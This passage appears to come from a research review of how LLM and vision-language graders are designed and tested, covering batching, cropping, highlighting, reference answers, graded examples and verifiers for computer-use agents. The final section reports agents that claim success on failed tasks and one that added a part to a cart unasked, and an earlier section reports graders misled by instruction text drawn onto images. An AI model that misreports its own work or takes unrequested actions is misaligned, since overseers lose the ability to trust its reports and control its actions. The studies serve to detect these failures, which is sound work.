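The tweet study's results on item batching are compatible with those of Xie and Alanwar, though they appear to conflict. The tweet study found that batches of up to 100 lowered most models' accuracy by less than 2 points, while Xie and Alanwar found that regrouping batches of 25 changed 11–22% of decisions on two tasks. By the identity given earlier, if accuracy on a yes-or-no question falls from 90% to 88%, the flip rate can be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

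These results conflict with the conclusion that batching is "safe" for every purpose. It may be safe for a researcher who needs only average accuracy over a large collection of tweets, but not where individual verdicts have consequences. Even the researcher should check whether the share of items in each category has shifted, as the share of flagged comments did in Xie and Alanwar's experiments. Comparing the net loss with the disagreement between human coders does not help, because accuracy can fall by only 2 points when many more labels have changed, and those changes depend on an arbitrary choice of which items are batched together.

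Grading items in batches can also be more accurate than grading each one alone. Averaging over many reshuffled batches was more accurate in Korikov and colleagues' tests, and majority voting sometimes was in Xie and Alanwar's.

Task difficulty explains part of the variation between studies. Accuracy on an easy task, such as Xie and Alanwar's star ratings, can be stable because few items are close enough to the cut-off for batching to change their verdicts. A test of batching on clear-cut examples will therefore underestimate its effect on borderline ones.

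Model strength explains less. Batching hurt weaker graders more in the tweet study and in training, and separate calls helped the smaller models on BioTAQ. But on coding trajectories, Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of the six models with one criterion per call, then lost 20 points with only two per call.

Evidence length is the most likely reason that criterion batching harmed the grading of coding trajectories much more than the grading of research reports, but the two sets also differed in other ways. The reports met 39% of their criteria and the trajectories met 83%, and the prompts and kinds of requirements were different. To isolate the effect of length, a study would have to apply the same criteria to shorter and longer versions of the same trajectory, with the decisive evidence in both.

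## Tests of cropped and highlighted evidence

Cropping removes everything outside a chosen region of the evidence, so it can save tokens, unlike highlighting, which marks a region but keeps all the evidence.

### Cropping to a handwritten answer

McGinness tested cropping directly on the friction question from the Australian Physics Olympiad. Eight open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, marked 126 handwritten answers both from the full two-page scan and from a crop around the answer. McGinness used two prompts, one requesting only the mark and the other telling the model to think step by step first. The table shows the share of marks that matched the human marks.

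| Model | Mark only, full scan | Mark only, crop | Step by step, full scan | Step by step, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
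| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

McGinness reports that cropping raised average accuracy from 0.728 to 0.840 with the mark-only prompt and from 0.734 to 0.817 with step-by-step reasoning. The figures for individual models average about 0.02 lower but show nearly the same gains. Cropping also more than halved the number of tokens.

Scores were higher with the crop in 15 of the 16 comparisons. That consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain, since a difference of a few points on 126 answers could be chance. The exception was the strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which scored 0.94 in both formats with the mark-only prompt. It got about 6% of answers wrong in each format, but these may have been different answers, so up to 12% of students could have received a different mark.

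This crop was unusually safe because the answer was one word long, always appeared in the same place and had a generous margin around it. The experiment provides no evidence about highlighting because nobody drew a box on the scan, although the paper calls its crops "bounding boxes".

### What a crop can leave out

For many verdicts, a grader needs to see more than one word of the evidence. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Again*, point out that a number must be read with its unit, a mark on a chart with its axis, and a value in a document with its field label. Suppose a question asks for an acceleration with its unit, and a tight crop shows "9.8" but cuts off the "m/s²" after it. Even a grader that reads the crop perfectly will mark a correct answer wrong, and it may have no way to tell that the unit was cut off.

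Research on learned cropping, in which one model chooses a region for another to read, gives some idea of how much context matters. These experiments test question answering, so they are indirect evidence about grading. In *CropVLM*, Carvalho, Dias and Martins (2025) trained a small model to choose a crop for each question, rewarding it more when the crop, shown with the full image, made the correct answer more likely.

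On four benchmarks of text in photographs, documents and infographics, the answering model averaged 50.2 with the full image, 48.6 with the crop alone and 52.6 with both. Using the crop alone lowered the score most on scanned documents, from 60.1 to 54.7, but raised it on infographics, from 26.8 to 29.7. Training always supplied the full image alongside the crop, so it did little to encourage crops that included surrounding context. A cropping model trained to produce crops that stand alone might do better.

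For one set of photographs, people had marked the region that contained the answer. Enlarging this region modestly could raise accuracy, while shrinking it even slightly lowered it. Carvalho and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning led the cropping model to choose larger regions, whose average size rose from 13% to 29% of the image. The share of crops that contained the whole human-marked region rose from 23% to 64%.

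Much of the benefit of cropping came from making small details legible. Many vision models shrink images before processing them, and a crop loses less detail when shrunk. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, adding a crop raised the average over seven benchmarks by 10.7 points when the model processed images at up to 448 × 448 pixels, but by only 0.4 points at 1,792 × 1,792. McGinness attributes the gains on the friction question mainly to the removal of distractions, but the crop may also have made the handwriting clearer for some of those models.

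Zhu and colleagues measure how useful a crop is by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid q, g, c) - \log p(y \mid q, g),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $q$ the question, $g$ a low-resolution view of the whole image and $c$ the crop. If the crop raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The median useful crop covered about a fifth of the image.

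The best crop also depended on the model. When Zhu and colleagues gave one model the crop that had helped another most, the first model gained on average only 44% as much as it did from its own best crop. A designer who switches graders should therefore test the crops again.

Zhu and colleagues used these measurements to train a router, a small component that decides from the whole image whether to add a crop and where. On about 800 questions, it corrected 107 of one model's errors and caused 27 new ones. Accuracy rose by 10 points, and 17% of the answers switched between right and wrong. On charts, where much of the meaning depends on the layout, the router corrected nine errors and caused six.

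Adding a crop to the full image uses more tokens. The router raised the average from 256 visual tokens to 391. A designer could offset some of this increase by sending the full image at a lower resolution. In the tests by Carvalho and colleagues, a model that read images at 1,024 pixels with a crop scored 50.9, slightly more than the same model at 2,048 pixels without one. A system faces a similar choice between detail and context when it selects a few screenshots from an agent's long run.

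### Boxes drawn on images

Some researchers already use highlights to direct a grader. In *LatentLens*, a study of how vision-language models represent small patches of an image, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) drew a red box around each patch and asked GPT-5 whether any of five candidate descriptions fitted it. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators with a kappa of 0.68 over 1,020 cases. This suggests that the whole setup works fairly well, but it does not show how much the box contributed. Krojer and colleagues also found that full sentences could distract the grader, so they showed it only the matching word from each.

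Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, isolated the effect of drawn boxes on graders. They generated 500 images, many deliberately made to depart from the instruction, and asked models to score how well each image followed it. They then drew boxes around the main objects and asked again. The table gives the change in average score.

| Grader | People | Animals | Illustrations | Indoor scenes |
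|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +49.1% | +77.9% | +5.7% | +80.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | +14.9% | +18.0% | −1.5% | +13.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.3% | +6.6% | −8.0% | +0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +5.3% | −6.9% | −2.9% | −0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +6.8% | +14.5% | −5.8% | +28.4% |

The percentage gains are large partly because the scores started low. With boxes, GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05, less than one point. Still, brightening the same images or adding a black border raised the average by only 13.7%, much less than the boxes did. But for GPT-4.1-mini, boxes lowered the average across the four categories by 1.0%, while brightening raised it by 5.9% and a black border raised it by 10.4%.

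Hwang and colleagues call the higher scores unfair inflation, but they did not measure whether the boxes made the scores agree less with human ones. Human annotators gave the indoor scenes an average of 2.48. If GPT-4o and the annotators used the same scale, the boxes moved GPT-4o's average closer to the human one, although GPT-4o could still have scored individual images inaccurately.

Telling the grader to disregard superficial changes did not reliably help. Boxes raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score by 1.4% when the prompt included this instruction, and by 4.1% when the model reasoned step by step. Hwang and colleagues suggest that boxes guide the model's attention while it reasons.

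All these boxes surrounded objects that were in the image, so the experiment doesn't show whether a misplaced box would mislead a grader. The closest evidence is from a test of added text, in which Hwang and colleagues wrote the instruction itself across the image. All five graders in the table gave higher average scores in every category, with increases of up to 44% for GPT-4o and 110% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, even though the added words are no evidence that the image follows the instruction. Misleading marks are a particular risk when whoever made the work can also add marks to it.

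The style of a mark can matter as well as its presence. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision models on questions about marked points, such as which of two points is closer to the camera. It compared 16 variants of the usual small red circle on the same images and questions. Accuracy changed by up to 21%, and for each model, at least one variant made a statistically significant difference.

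On the depth questions, the size of the marker and the position of its label generally mattered more than its color or shape, but no style was best for all models. On one small test, replacing circles with squares lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 76% to 64% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78% to 85%. Feng and colleagues also found that JPEG compression too slight for people to notice could change the ranking of the models on that test. This evidence is indirect because none of the models was grading, but a grader judging a marked region also needs to connect the mark with the right part of the image.

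### Marked words in text

In text, a highlight is usually a pair of delimiters, such as double angle brackets around a word. Small models can be very sensitive to such characters. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at looking up the value for a key ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter in the prompt. Because this was a lookup task, the result is weak evidence of how a delimiter would affect a grader's verdict.

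Research on the inner workings of language models regularly gives graders text with marked words. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that responds to particular words or contexts. One model writes an explanation of the feature, such as "verbs that introduce a quotation", and a second model grades the explanation by using it to make predictions. In detection, the grader reads unmarked passages and predicts which activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fuzzing, in which the passages contain marked words and the grader predicts whether those words activate the feature.

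Fuzzing deliberately includes misplaced marks. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), half the examples had correct marks. A quarter activated the feature but had the wrong words marked, and the other quarter did not activate it and were marked at random. A grader that accepts a wrong mark makes an error, but its task is to judge the marks, so the test does not show whether a misplaced mark would mislead a grader answering a different question about the passage.

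The number of marked words can also give away the correct verdict. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about features. In passages that activated the feature, the program marked only words with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In the other passages, it marked a fixed number of words, based on how many words had any activation in the first group. More words have some activation than reach 30% of the peak, so the other passages had more marks, 3.6 per passage compared with 1.9.

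Chen wrote a rule that checked only whether the number of marks differed from the number used for wrong marks, ignoring the explanation and the text. Over 1,001 runs, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838. A version that was not given the number in advance scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

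The best balanced accuracy (BA) that any such rule can reach depends on how differently the program marks the two kinds of passage:

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV}).$$

The total variation distance (TV) between passages with correct marks and passages with wrong marks is the largest difference between the two kinds in the probability of any set of mark patterns. If passages with correct marks have two marks 90% of the time and four otherwise, while passages with wrong marks always have four, TV is 0.9. A rule that labels marks correct when there are two and wrong when there are four then has a balanced accuracy of 0.95. If each pattern is as likely in one kind of passage as in the other, TV is zero and no rule based on the patterns can do better than guessing.

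Cropping left another clue to the correct verdict, because the program cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which put the peak on the ninth token 91% of the time. A rule that returned "correct" whenever the ninth token was marked scored 0.979.

The language models do not seem to have relied on counting marks, and removing the clues did not change the overall accuracy of the model Chen retested. Published rankings of features may therefore still be right. But a high score on these items is weak evidence for an explanation when a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's result beside each score and repeating the test with shuffled explanations. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) avoids clues from marks by showing the marks only to the model that writes the explanation and giving the grader unmarked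 text.

The same leak could spoil a test of highlighting in ordinary grading. If whoever places the highlights knows which answers are wrong, the number or position of the highlights may reveal the correct verdict, and highlighting would then look more helpful than it would be in practice.

### Graders that neglect the image

A verdict may stay the same after cropping because the crop kept everything important or because the grader wasn't using the image. For the friction question, the models had to use the image because the student's answer appeared only there. But when the answer is text about an image, a grader can reach a verdict from the text alone.

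In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two answers to a question about an image, with and without the image. Removing the image lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on one benchmark and less than 5 on another. On the first, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5%, and two models did slightly better without the image.

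These averages do not establish Zou and colleagues' conclusion that the graders are nearly blind to images. By the identity for flip rates, they are consistent with GPT-4o changing anywhere from 1% to 68% of its choices. The pattern of errors is more convincing. Four models were 41 to 60 points less accurate when the worse answer was the more informative one, with more detail and explanation.

In one example, the question asked for the name of a park, which the image did not show. The grader preferred an answer that invented a name, although the same model correctly replied that the name could not be determined when it was asked the question directly. Length explains only part of this preference. After Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59 points to 45. They also had graders first correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with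 the corrected version, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 models that scored single answers from 1 to 10. They replaced the image with a black rectangle and measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. A drop from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5, because the score could have fallen by at most 8. Answering the questions required the image, so a careful grader should have lowered its score substantially.

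The average fall was only 0.29, but it varied widely by model. It was 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on, and 0.19 for GPT-5.1. An unrelated image produced a larger average fall, 0.52, so the graders detected a contradiction more readily than missing evidence. Newer models have since replaced these, and the wide range is a reason to test each grader rather than assume they all neglect images.

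A grader without the image arguably should not give a score. Lee and colleagues therefore let three models decline to judge, and the models declined in 7–26% of cases across the tests. When evidence was missing, the scores they still gave fell even less than when they had to score every answer, so being forced to score does not explain why they neglect the evidence. Prompts that made the grader inspect the question, image and answer in turn helped somewhat. Averaged over nine tests, GPT-5 mini's overall reliability rose from 0.612 to 0.645, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 0.660 to 0.726.

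Some graders misjudge answers even when they can correctly identify the relevant visual detail. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers with copies in which they had changed a visual detail, such as a color or a count. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of pairs. When asked directly about the visual detail, it was wrong in some of these failures (14.0% of all pairs) and right in others (16.4%).

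A clearer crop could help with the first kind of error but is less likely to help with the second, where the grader could already read the detail. Training can address both. When Park and colleagues trained another grader, Flex-Judge, on similar altered answers, its error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Most of the improvement came from pairs in which Flex-Judge had read the detail correctly but had not used it.

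## Tests that add or remove reference answers and graded examples

A reference answer shows the grader what is correct, and a graded example shows it how strict to be. A strong example also shows what a correct answer contains if it answers the same question as the work being graded.

### Removing the reference answer

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, removed the reference solution from the prompt for a university exam in computer vision. They kept the rubric and marking guidelines, so the test measures only what the solution adds to them. Two people had marked each of the 570 students' code on a 35-point scale, and the average of their marks served as the standard. Their marks differed by 2.61 points on average.

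Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, went from too harsh to too lenient when it graded without the solution. Its marks rose by about five points on average, from 1.78 below the human marks to 3.30 above them. The mean error, which ignores whether a mark is too high or too low, grew only from 3.34 to 4.13 points.

The stronger Gemini 3 Flash depended less on the solution. On the first 100 students, removing the solution raised the mean error from 1.23 to 1.63 points and moved the average mark from 0.18 below the human average to 0.71 above it. The confidence intervals for the two errors overlap, so the loss of accuracy is uncertain, but the marks rose, as Flash-Lite's did. A grader without a solution may detect fewer of a student's omissions.

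One open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, graded better without the reference solution. With the solution, it marked students 7.35 points too low on average, and removing the solution reduced its mean error by 3.12 points. In its explanations, the model often penalized harmless differences from the solution, such as different variable names. Habibullah and colleagues interpret this as anchoring too strongly on the reference. On a second exam, in machine learning, removing the solution changed the model's error by only 0.16 points, so the problem depends on the exam as well as the model.

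In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Official solutions helped overall, reducing the models' errors and bringing their ranking of the answers closer to the human ranking. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, and most questions carried only one or two marks, so the result may not apply to students' long derivations.

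### Shortened and wrong references

Shortening a reference saves tokens without removing it entirely. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 whether a reference supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. One test used 40 answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Cutting the reference after its first sentence left accuracy unchanged at 0.95–0.975, while removing the whole reference lowered it to 0.55–0.75.

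The first result is weak evidence that shortening references is harmless, because one-sentence references stayed the same. For example, the entire reference for a question about which side of the road to drive on is "It depends on which country you are in".

The drop after removal is also hard to interpret. When Zhang instead supplied the reference for a different example, at most 5% of the TruthfulQA verdicts changed. An unrelated reference is no more informative than a missing one, so the graders could probably judge most of the answers from their training alone. In the removal test, the prompt had "(missing)" in place of the reference, and the graders may have been less likely to call an answer supported when there was nothing to support it.

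References mattered more on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose references cover several possible readings. Shortening them lowered accuracy by 20 to 24 points, and swapping them changed 34 to 50% of verdicts. Zhang had labeled an answer "partly supported" if it covered only some of the full reference, and kept these labels when the reference became shorter. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be correct verdicts on the shorter text. Even so, it is not safe to shorten the reference if the grader is meant to check completeness.

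Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and asked thirteen graders to judge answers against them. Graders scored well for accepting answers that matched the false reference and rejecting the true answer.

When the false reference was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The graders often rejected answers that matched the reference. More plausible false references lowered accuracy less, to 77.1% for GPT-4o. When the false reference matched the grader's own answer, accuracy hardly changed. The graders could therefore compare an answer with a reference, but tended to rely on their own knowledge when the reference contradicted it.

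Yeadon and colleagues report the opposite problem. When they supplied false solutions to the physics questions, the models followed the solutions and marked less accurately, although the ranking of the answers stayed intact. The two studies partly disagree because Lee and colleagues count following a false reference as correct, whereas Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error. GPT-5's high score in Lee and colleagues' study therefore means that it would usually reject a correct answer if the answer key were wrong.

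Deferring to the reference is useful when it contains a fact newer than the model's training data, and harmful when the reference is wrong. Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make graders follow the reference. A designer can find out how a particular grader behaves by putting a few deliberately false references into a test set.

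### Strictness, pass rates and ranking

A change in strictness can alter many verdicts without changing how the answers rank. Suppose human markers give ten essays 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16 and 18 marks out of 20, and the pass mark is 10. The table compares four automated graders with the human markers.

| Grader | Essays that pass | Mean error | Ranking of the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 6 | – | – |
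| 2 marks stricter on every essay | 4 | 2.0 | Same as human |
| 2 marks more lenient on every essay | 8 | 2.0 | Same as human |
| 4 marks stricter on every essay | 3 | 4.0 | Same as human |
| Gives every essay 11 | 10 | 3.2 | None |

The lenient grader passes twice as many essays as the one that is two marks too strict, yet both rank the essays in the correct order. Graded examples could correct either grader by showing that work the strict one would give an 8, and the lenient one a 12, deserves a 10.

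The last grader gives every essay the average human mark. Its mean error is lower than that of the grader that is four marks too strict, even though it doesn't distinguish good essays from bad ones. If examples reduce a grader's mean error, they may have improved its judgment or only moved its marks closer to the average.

Yeadon and colleagues had models mark 55 physics scripts of five essays each, with and without graded examples. Without examples, the models marked more harshly than humans and spread their marks more widely. Graded examples brought the average mark close to the human one and made the spread narrower than the human spread, but agreement with the human ranking stayed near zero. With 55 scripts, a measured rank correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.27 to 0.27, so the models may have had a weak ability to rank the scripts.

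### Where graded examples help

On other essays, graded examples raised agreement with human markers considerably. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, had Llama 4 Maverick score school essays with three graded examples per criterion, one low, one medium and one high. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Removing the examples lowered kappa from 0.663 to 0.503 on one essay task and from 0.638 to 0.508 on another. Two human raters agreed at 0.530 and 0.620 on the same tasks, so the examples took the model from below human agreement to above it. Kappa depends on how strictly the model marks as well as how it ranks the essays, so the gain could come from either.

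*Learning to Grade Efficiently* (Manakina and Bogdanov, 2026) found a similar benefit on essays from IELTS, an English test scored from 1 to 9. Adding high-scoring and low-scoring examples reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's mean error from about 1.45 to 1.0 when it gave one overall score, and from 1.55 to 0.85 when it graded four criteria separately. These figures are rough because each method graded different essays, and the two methods without examples graded only 45 and 67 essays.

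*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models assign texts from four collections to reading levels, with or without examples of each level, and measured ranking and exact scores separately. The first example per level raised the average rank correlation from 0.603 to 0.646. Further examples did not raise it again, but the share of texts placed at exactly the right level kept growing. The later examples apparently helped the models find the boundaries between levels, as one would expect if examples teach models how strict to be.

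The benefit of graded examples depended on the texts and the model. In the collection with the longest documents, every increase in the number of examples lowered the rank correlation, from 0.797 with none to 0.751 with the most. The first example raised the correlation by only 0.016 when the model had built-in reasoning, but by 0.080 when a model scored directly. Results from older graders may therefore overstate how much examples help current ones.

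Graded examples helped little on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the grader must find the best of four chatbot answers. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.4 score each answer separately from 1 to 10. Some prompts included previously scored answers to other questions, and others did not.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one score per answer | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
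|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad answer | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The single-score figures have a margin of error of about 2.1 points, as large as the biggest gain among them. Averaging eight scores helped far more than any example, and adding examples when averaging made almost no difference.

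But this benchmark could hardly have revealed the main benefit of graded examples, which is to set how strict a grader is. A grader that becomes one point stricter on all four answers still picks the same winner, except where scores reach the ends of the scale. GPT-5.4 had also scored the examples itself, so they contained no information about how strict people are. Lail's results are a good reason not to pay for such examples when the task is to choose the best answer, but they provide little evidence about a grader that has to apply a pass mark.

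### Calibration or anchoring

Two accounts could explain why graded examples change scores. In the calibration account, the grader learns from the examples what quality of work earns each mark. In the anchoring account, the grader gives marks closer to those in the prompt, whatever the quality of the work. The two are easy to confuse because a few low-marked examples would improve an overly lenient grader under either account.

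The computer-vision exam gives an ambiguous result of this kind. Two worked examples per question moved Flash-Lite's average mark from 1.78 points below the human average to 1.09 above it, while its mean error fell only from 3.34 to 3.03. Gemini 3 Flash, whose average mark almost exactly matched the human average, had marked the examples. If Flash-Lite had simply learned the right strictness from them, its average should have ended near the human average too. It may have anchored on the examples' marks, or two examples per question may have been too few to represent the standard.

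Changing the order of the examples distinguishes the accounts better, because the information in them stays the same. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on school-leaving exams, which are graded from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). The model guessed the grade of each example before seeing the correct one. It then graded too harshly when the examples ran from best to worst, and too generously when they ran from worst to best. In both cases, its grades moved toward the grade of the last example.

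Mixing the order did not solve the problem because it made the grades of very good and very bad exams less accurate. In another version, the examples were texts similar to the exam, and a very good or very bad example often pulled the grades toward the latest examples. Kubesch and colleagues describe the direction of these shifts in trial runs but not their size. The model was also a poor grader overall, since its final grade matched the human one on at most about a third of the exams. The pull may be weaker in a grader that judges the essays well.

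Huynh and colleagues saw the same effect when Llama 3.1 405B scored interviews with applicants for healthcare courses. When the model was given four or more examples, its scores moved strongly toward the score of the last example. For one interview question, they also varied the number of examples and the spread of the examples' scores, with the results below.

| Examples | Agreement (quadratic weighted kappa) |
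|---|---|
| None | 0.215 |
| One low | 0.278 |
| One high | 0.257 |
| Three low | 0.329 |
| Three high | 0.280 |
| One low, one medium, one high | 0.363 |
| Four low | 0.274 |
| Four high | 0.212 |
| Two low, one medium, one high | 0.329 |

The set that covered the whole range did best, as the calibration account predicts. Anchoring could produce the same result, however, if the effects of high-scoring and low-scoring examples cancel out. Low-scoring examples worked better than high-scoring ones, probably because the model tended to score too generously. Performance fell when the number of high-scoring examples rose from three to four. This is harder to reconcile with calibration, since adding a fourth example should not undo the benefit of the first three. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because Huynh and colleagues compared many sets on a single question.

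Evidence is mixed on whether examples are more informative when they resemble the work being graded, as they should be if they work by calibration. In the interviews, using the three most similar responses as examples gave an agreement of 0.292, compared with 0.363 for the fixed set. Most of the retrieved responses had high scores, so they covered little of the scale. On the Austrian exams, a single similar text raised agreement on the final grade from 0.29 to 0.48, about the same as a fixed set of the best, average and worst texts (0.46). With seven similar texts, agreement was 0.38. Lail's example from another category worked as well as a good answer from the same category, but neither had much effect.

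A random score provides a cleaner test of anchoring because it contains no information about the answer or the right strictness, so calibration cannot explain a shift toward it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had graders score answers from 0 to 5 and, in one condition, showed them a random number below 4 presented as an earlier grader's score. Another condition mentioned that the answer was a revision but gave no earlier score, which helps separate the effect of the number from the effect of saying the answer had been revised. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the grader's independence. Those scores were for the same piece of work, whereas a direct test of graded examples would keep the example texts and randomly change their marks.

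Anchoring also means that the choice between fixed and retrieved examples affects fairness. If the grader sees the same examples in the same order for every student, a designer can measure the resulting shift against human marks and correct for it. When examples are retrieved separately for each essay, two equally good essays may get different marks because the grader saw different examples. Neighboring essays in a batch can have a similar effect by acting as unintended examples.

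## Comparisons of complete systems that check computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates software as a person would, by clicking, typing and scrolling. Each step leaves a screenshot and a log entry, so a long run can produce hundreds of both. The grader has to decide from this record, called a trajectory, and the user's instruction whether the agent did what the user asked. Unlike most essays, a trajectory may be too long for the grader to read in full.

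The main danger is a false success, in which the agent reports that it has finished a task it failed. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders on 1,019 human-labelled trajectories from web, phone and desktop tasks. The models accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the human annotators had disagreed, the best model scored below 70% and the average was 52%. Failed runs were also markedly longer than successful ones, so a fixed limit on screenshots removes the most evidence from failed runs, which most need checking.

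### Ways to shorten a trajectory

Most methods of shortening a trajectory remove whole screenshots.

| What the grader receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The last few screenshots | Anything that happened earlier and is no longer on the screen |
| Every screenshot, usually shrunk | Fine detail, or one decisive screenshot among hundreds |
| The most relevant screenshots for the whole task | Requirements that only a few screenshots bear on |
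| The most relevant screenshots for each criterion | Actions that no criterion mentions |
| Several screenshots merged into one image | Fine detail |
| Whatever the grader chooses to open | Screenshots it has no reason to open |

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, built a benchmark of runs that look successful whether or not they are. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. After review, the benchmark had 1,373 tasks (523 successes and 850 failures), with a median of 121 steps. Reviewers did not accept another 327 recordings as successes because they could not resolve their doubts about them.

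One instruction asked for a logo with a triangular accent, made in the drawing programs Inkscape and GIMP. The 115-step recording paired with it comes from the other instruction and shows a pentagon instead. The pentagon is plainly visible on the canvas at step 38 and remains in the final logo. The later recoloring and export go as requested, so a grader that sees only the final image could easily take the finished logo as proof of success without checking the shape.

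In other runs, the decisive evidence disappears from the screen before the run ends. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that chose a park and gave a plausible answer. A map on the screen 18 steps before the end showed a closer park, but two of the three comparison graders accepted the run.

Lù and colleagues gave a grader only the instruction and the final screenshot. It accepted 41% of the successful runs and 43% of the failed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the action log but no screenshots, balanced accuracy was 57.7%.

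The final screenshot reveals more about ordinary failures, where an agent may have stopped in a visibly wrong place. In *VeriCUA*, a model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot judged real agents' runs on three benchmarks. Its recall and false positive rates give balanced accuracies of about 77% on phone tasks, 74% on desktop tasks and 68% on scientific software. In another test, giving a one-call grader more screenshots from the end of the run improved its accuracy on the hard cases from OSReward but made little difference on the full set. A designer who tests only on ordinary runs may therefore conclude that the last few screenshots are enough, and miss the subtler failures.

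### How the Universal Verifier selects screenshots

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, released in April 2026, selects screenshots separately for each criterion. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two earlier graders of web agents. The WebVoyager grader receives every screenshot, or the last 30 if there are too many, along with the agent's final answer but not the full action log. WebJudge scores each screenshot's relevance to the task and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. It also receives the full action log, but not the final answer.

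The Universal Verifier works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the instruction alone. It does not see the trajectory, so it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did.
2. A model scores the rubric from the action log, without screenshots.
3. A model scores each screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, using one call per screenshot.
4. For each criterion, the program keeps the most relevant screenshots, up to a fixed number such as five. Later screenshots win ties. If a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the program can drop earlier ones that score below 5.
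5. A model extracts the evidence from each selected screenshot. If a screenshot is relevant to several criteria, one call covers them all.
6. A model rescores the rubric with this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent's claims, the screenshot takes precedence.
7. Further calls look for unrequested side effects and decide whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

In one run, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The last of the 14 screenshots scored 10 for progress with the purchase but 0 for identifying the right product. Two screenshots from the middle of the run scored 9 and 10 for identifying the product. A grader shown only the last screenshot could have seen that the agent was buying something, but not whether the magazines had recommended it.

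Selecting evidence by criterion can miss mistakes, since a rubric written in advance cannot list everything an agent might do wrong. One agent, asked to compare shipping options for a car part, also added the part to the shopping cart. The separate check for side effects is meant to catch such actions.

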